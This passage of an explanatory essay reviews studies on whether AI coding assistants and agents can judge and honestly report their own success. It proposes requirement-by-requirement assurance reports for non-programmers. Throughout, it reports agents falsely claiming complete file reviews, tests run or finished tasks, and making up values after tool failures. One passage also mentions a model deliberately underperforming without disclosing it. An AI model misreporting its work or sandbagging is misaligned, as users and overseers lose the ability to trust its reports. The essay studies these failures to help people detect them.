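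Spiess and colleagues then used known results to rescale the models' confidence. This reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.32 to 0.03, but part of the improvement was misleading. If a model's confidence has little to do with whether its code works, rescaling moves every estimate close to the average success rate, an effect they call "bucket collapse". After rescaling, GPT-3.5's stated confidence for line completion had a skill score of zero, the same as the assistant that always reports 70%. The best skill score after rescaling was 0.15, a modest but real gain, since the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

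Rescaling confidence scores also requires a record of past results. It sometimes took more than 64 results before rescaling helped, and an adjustment learned from line completions made the confidence scores for whole functions much worse. Someone who asks for one program a month would need over five years to collect that many results, and to record them correctly they would have to notice every silent failure.

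### Can coding agents predict their own success?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult changes to real software projects. A second agent using the same model then examined each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct. The last column of the table shows the Brier score each model would have had if all its estimates had equaled its true success rate.

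| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC | Brier score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three models were heavily overconfident, and their estimates were nearly the same for changes that worked and changes that failed. Estimates made before seeing any solution separated successes from failures slightly better, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. Claude's growing doubts during the work didn't help predict failure, since its estimates fell over the course of 97% of the tasks, by similar amounts whether it went on to succeed or fail.

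Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a change would work reduced the share of failed changes given at least 70%, from 72% to 45% across all three models. In one case, a reviewer without this instruction saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it 85%. A reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information and gave the change, which did fail, 25%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad changes about equally, so the model was no better at telling them apart.

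Models may be overconfident because they lack feedback, the reason Panko gave for overconfidence among spreadsheet authors. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested the effect of feedback in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure, and chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them. After each contract the model accepted, they told it whether it had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned by the fifth contract to accept only about half the offers, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Every model was still overconfident after nine contracts.

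The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. An assistant told to ask for help whenever it is unsure may therefore rarely ask.

Newer models still struggle to judge finished work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten agents each review 1,090 pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, without knowing who had written them. The agents judged 53% of the programs correctly. Seven of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The wrong programs were difficult cases, since an agent had already submitted each one as finished. Faults in a thirty-line script may be easier to see.

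Other results are more encouraging. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from a bank of its past runs. On AppWorld, a set of tasks using simulated personal apps, this method had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. On a benchmark of software repairs, stated confidence reached 0.70 to 0.83, well above the figures of Kaddour and colleagues, who used different models and harder tasks. The company behind an assistant could keep a bank of past runs, but a lone user couldn't.

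A more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 general questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A confidence figure may also leave out security. Most studies of code count a program as correct if it passes its tests, and *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) claims to be the first to compare confidence with security flaws instead. A user who reads "95% confident" may not realise that the figure covers only ordinary behaviour.

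### Reports of work that nobody did

Besides making overconfident predictions, an assistant can falsely claim to have done something, such as run a test or read a file. These claims are easier to check than predictions because the agent's log records its actions.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread.

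| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It had read everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It had not read everything | 152 | 19.6% |

The prompts had asked the agents to describe the scope of their review, so the agents could have mentioned any gap there. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. A bill splitter has too few files for this to matter, but Else's folder of invoices is much like the sets in the experiment. If an assistant skipped one invoice, the costs in his statement would still look plausible.

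False or unsupported claims are also common in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew 435 reports from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the record of the preceding work and found at least one such claim in 37% of the reports.

They also studied 339 claims agents retracted after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated how well the task had gone. In one conversation, a user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code skipped every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. Fixing such problems took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user. Each of these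 claims was discovered because somebody challenged it, which a person who can't read code may not know how to do.

Agents get the least warning of mistakes on tasks where nobody will notice a wrong result. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that worked on business records and almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. A misspelled field name produced an error that the agent could correct, but breaking a company policy produced no error. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims of success with the state of the apps they were supposed to change. On AppWorld, agents that explicitly signalled completion did so in 75.8% of the tasks they failed. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents announced success after little investigation. AI models acting as judges were a poor safeguard because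 they tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool returned no usable value, agents made up a value or a reason for not giving one in 10% to 25% of cases. When the tool clearly signalled that it had failed, they reported this honestly. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions that named a way to report a failure cut dishonest answers to about a tenth. A bill splitter that converts currencies should therefore show an explicit error when the exchange-rate service doesn't respond, so that neither the program nor the assistant guesses the rate.

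### What the laboratories report

AI companies now measure how often their own models falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely to do this than its predecessors. Under pressure, it is less honest than other recent Claude models, and it more often knowingly makes false statements when it is instructed to and the harm seems low.

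Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as putting the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The two tests measured different things, so both figures may be accurate, but a low rate on one kind of task does not guarantee a low rate on another. Another secondary account, *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), reports that Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions found the model skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and stating guesses as facts.

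An agent can also do less than its best without disclosing it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done this on some tasks.

### How people judge AI-written code

Users don't reliably correct for any of this. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave people security-related programming tasks and let only some of them use an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), a review, reports that the study included five tasks in three programming languages. It also mentions an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people writing C with AI suggestions produced only about 10% more security bugs than a control group. How much an assistant harms security therefore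 seems to depend on the task, and both experiments used assistants that are now several generations old. Users' misplaced confidence may be the more lasting problem, because it doesn't depend on how many flaws the code has.

One way to reduce overconfidence is to mark the doubtful parts of a program. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested three versions of a code-completion tool with 30 programmers. The first had no highlighting, the second highlighted the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability, and the third highlighted the tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer would most likely edit. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the tool highlighted likely edits, but highlighting low-probability tokens did not bring the same gains. They also wanted the tool to explain why it highlighted a passage and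 to let them control how much it highlighted.

Highlighted code is of little use to someone who can't read it. The closest evidence comes from Virk and Liu's study of marketing and sales staff, which tested how well they understood an AI's analysis rather than how they reacted to its confidence. In one task, showing the analysis in separate steps seemed to help them notice an omission, but listing alternative methods beside each step seemed to undo the benefit. The groups were very small, but the results favour a short list of concrete facts over a complete technical account. There appears to be no study of how people who can't read code respond to a percentage, a highlighted passage or a list of unchecked requirements in a program made for them.

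### Four forms of message

| Form | Example for the bill splitter | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A percentage | "90% likely to be correct" | Takes a second to read | Gives no hint of what might be wrong |
| Highlighted passages | The line that divides the total is shaded | Points to a place in the code | The user has to understand the code |
| A list of assumptions | "The total already includes the tip" | The user can correct it without reading code | Doesn't reveal whether the program works |
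| A report sorted by requirement | "Refunds: failed" | Separates what somebody tested from what nobody did | Takes longer to read, and can itself be wrong |

A list of assumptions is especially useful for things the user forgot to mention. Unlike asking questions before building, it takes no time unless the user spots a wrong assumption. But the assistant can list only the assumptions it recognises, so refunds won't be on the list if it never considered them.

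Sion and April propose the sorted report, which they call an assurance report. For each requirement, it gives a status, the tests or other evidence behind that status, and anything the tests did not cover. For a bill splitter that handles ordinary bills correctly, it might look like this:

| Status | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed** | Refunds add up | A $10.00 refund to three people came out as $3.33 each, one cent short |
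| **Not checked** | The total includes the tip | You didn't mention tips, so the program assumes they are already included |
| **Not checked** | The form reads typed amounts correctly | The tests sent amounts straight to the calculation |
| **Checked** | Shares add up to the bill | No failures in 100,000 random bills of up to $1,000, for two to ten people |
| **Checked** | Shares differ by at most one cent | The same 100,000 bills |

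The user can act on each row without reading code. She can ask for a correction, decide not to enter refunds, answer the question about tips, or type in a bill of $10.00 and see what happens. The example failure also makes it easy for her to confirm the fault.

The report is only useful if "checked" means a check took place. Since agents often misstate what they did, the model that wrote the program shouldn't fill in the status column from memory. Ordinary software can copy the results from the test log, and a model can then put them into plain words. This can still go wrong, as it did with the faulty harness in Sion and April's experiment. They conclude that such software should reject any evidence it can't execute. In the bill splitter's report, a test that never ran would go under "not checked".

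A second model can also compare the report with the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this with GPT-6 Astra, using the kinds of false claim they had found. It scored 93% on 419 real reports, averaged over honest and unfaithful reports, with penalties for both missed claims and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they gave it the log and just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. This simpler method still works well enough to be worth trying in a fresh conversation if the user can supply both the report and the log.

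### A number or a list of evidence?

The best argument for reporting confidence as a number is that it helps people decide how much to check. Spiess and colleagues suggest that a team could accept code quickly when confidence is high, review it carefully when confidence is moderate, and reject it when confidence is low. An individual can do something similar. If a wrong answer would cost $200 and checking takes $5 worth of effort, checking isn't worthwhile at 99% confidence, where the expected loss is $2, but it is at 95%, where the expected loss is $10. A list of evidence doesn't provide this comparison, and someone with fifty small programs can't study a report on each one.

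The calculation is wrong if the assistant's stated confidence is wrong. If an assistant states 99% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, the expected loss is $60 instead of $2. The user of a single program can't detect this, because the program is either right or wrong, and both outcomes are consistent with 99%. Checking the assistant's calibration requires many programs with known results.

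A single percentage also doesn't show whose use it describes. The bill splitter that rounds down often fails for some people and never for others, so any one figure for the program would mislead some of them.

Sion and April leave an overall score out of their report because nobody yet has an empirical basis for combining different kinds of evidence into one number. For example, it is hard to say how many successful random tests would make up for an untested web form. This is a good reason to avoid an overall percentage, but the report can still give numbers for individual requirements. If 100,000 random bills produce no failures, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.003% of bills like those tested would fail. This figure comes from test results, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and its row in the report states which bills it covers.

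Specific evidence also helps the assistant repair the program. Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that their work had failed, and repeated this after each unsuccessful repair. For the two models they tested this way, naming the failed tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that the work had failed. A user who reports that a $10.00 refund came out a cent short is therefore likely to get a correct program sooner than one who says only that something is wrong.

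For most one-off programs, the sorted report seems the better choice, with numbers only where they come from tests. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, because no user study has tested this form of report. Sion and April's example of a report is an illustration, and their experiment produced no reports for people to read. They write that a user study is still needed to find out whether such a report helps people make better-calibrated decisions about releasing software than ordinary test results do. Their proposal is aimed at organisations that release software, so a study for one-off programs would need participants who can't read code. It should include both correct programs and programs with silent failures, and count how often people accept a faulty program and how often they reject a good one.

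### When people stop reading the warnings

A warning in any form does little good if users ignore it. Suppose one program in ten is faulty, and an assistant warns about 80% of the faulty programs but also about 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 programs, 8 warnings will be justified and 27 will be false alarms. A user who investigates them will find nothing wrong about three times out of four, and may reasonably stop looking.

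Even accurate warnings can lose their effect when repeated. In an Anthropic experiment, testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after many approval requests. A standard warning such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important results" may be true, but it applies equally to every program. Like an assistant that always reports 70% confidence, it doesn't help users tell which programs are more likely to be wrong.

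A report can also grow so long that nobody reads it. An assistant could list hundreds of things it didn't check about a bill splitter, from negative group sizes to the colour of the button. To keep the list short, it could start with failures, then give the few unchecked points most likely to change the user's result, and leave out the rest unless someone asks. The order depends on the user. The row about refunds matters little to someone who will split one bill tonight, but it should come first for the treasurer of a club that often returns deposits.
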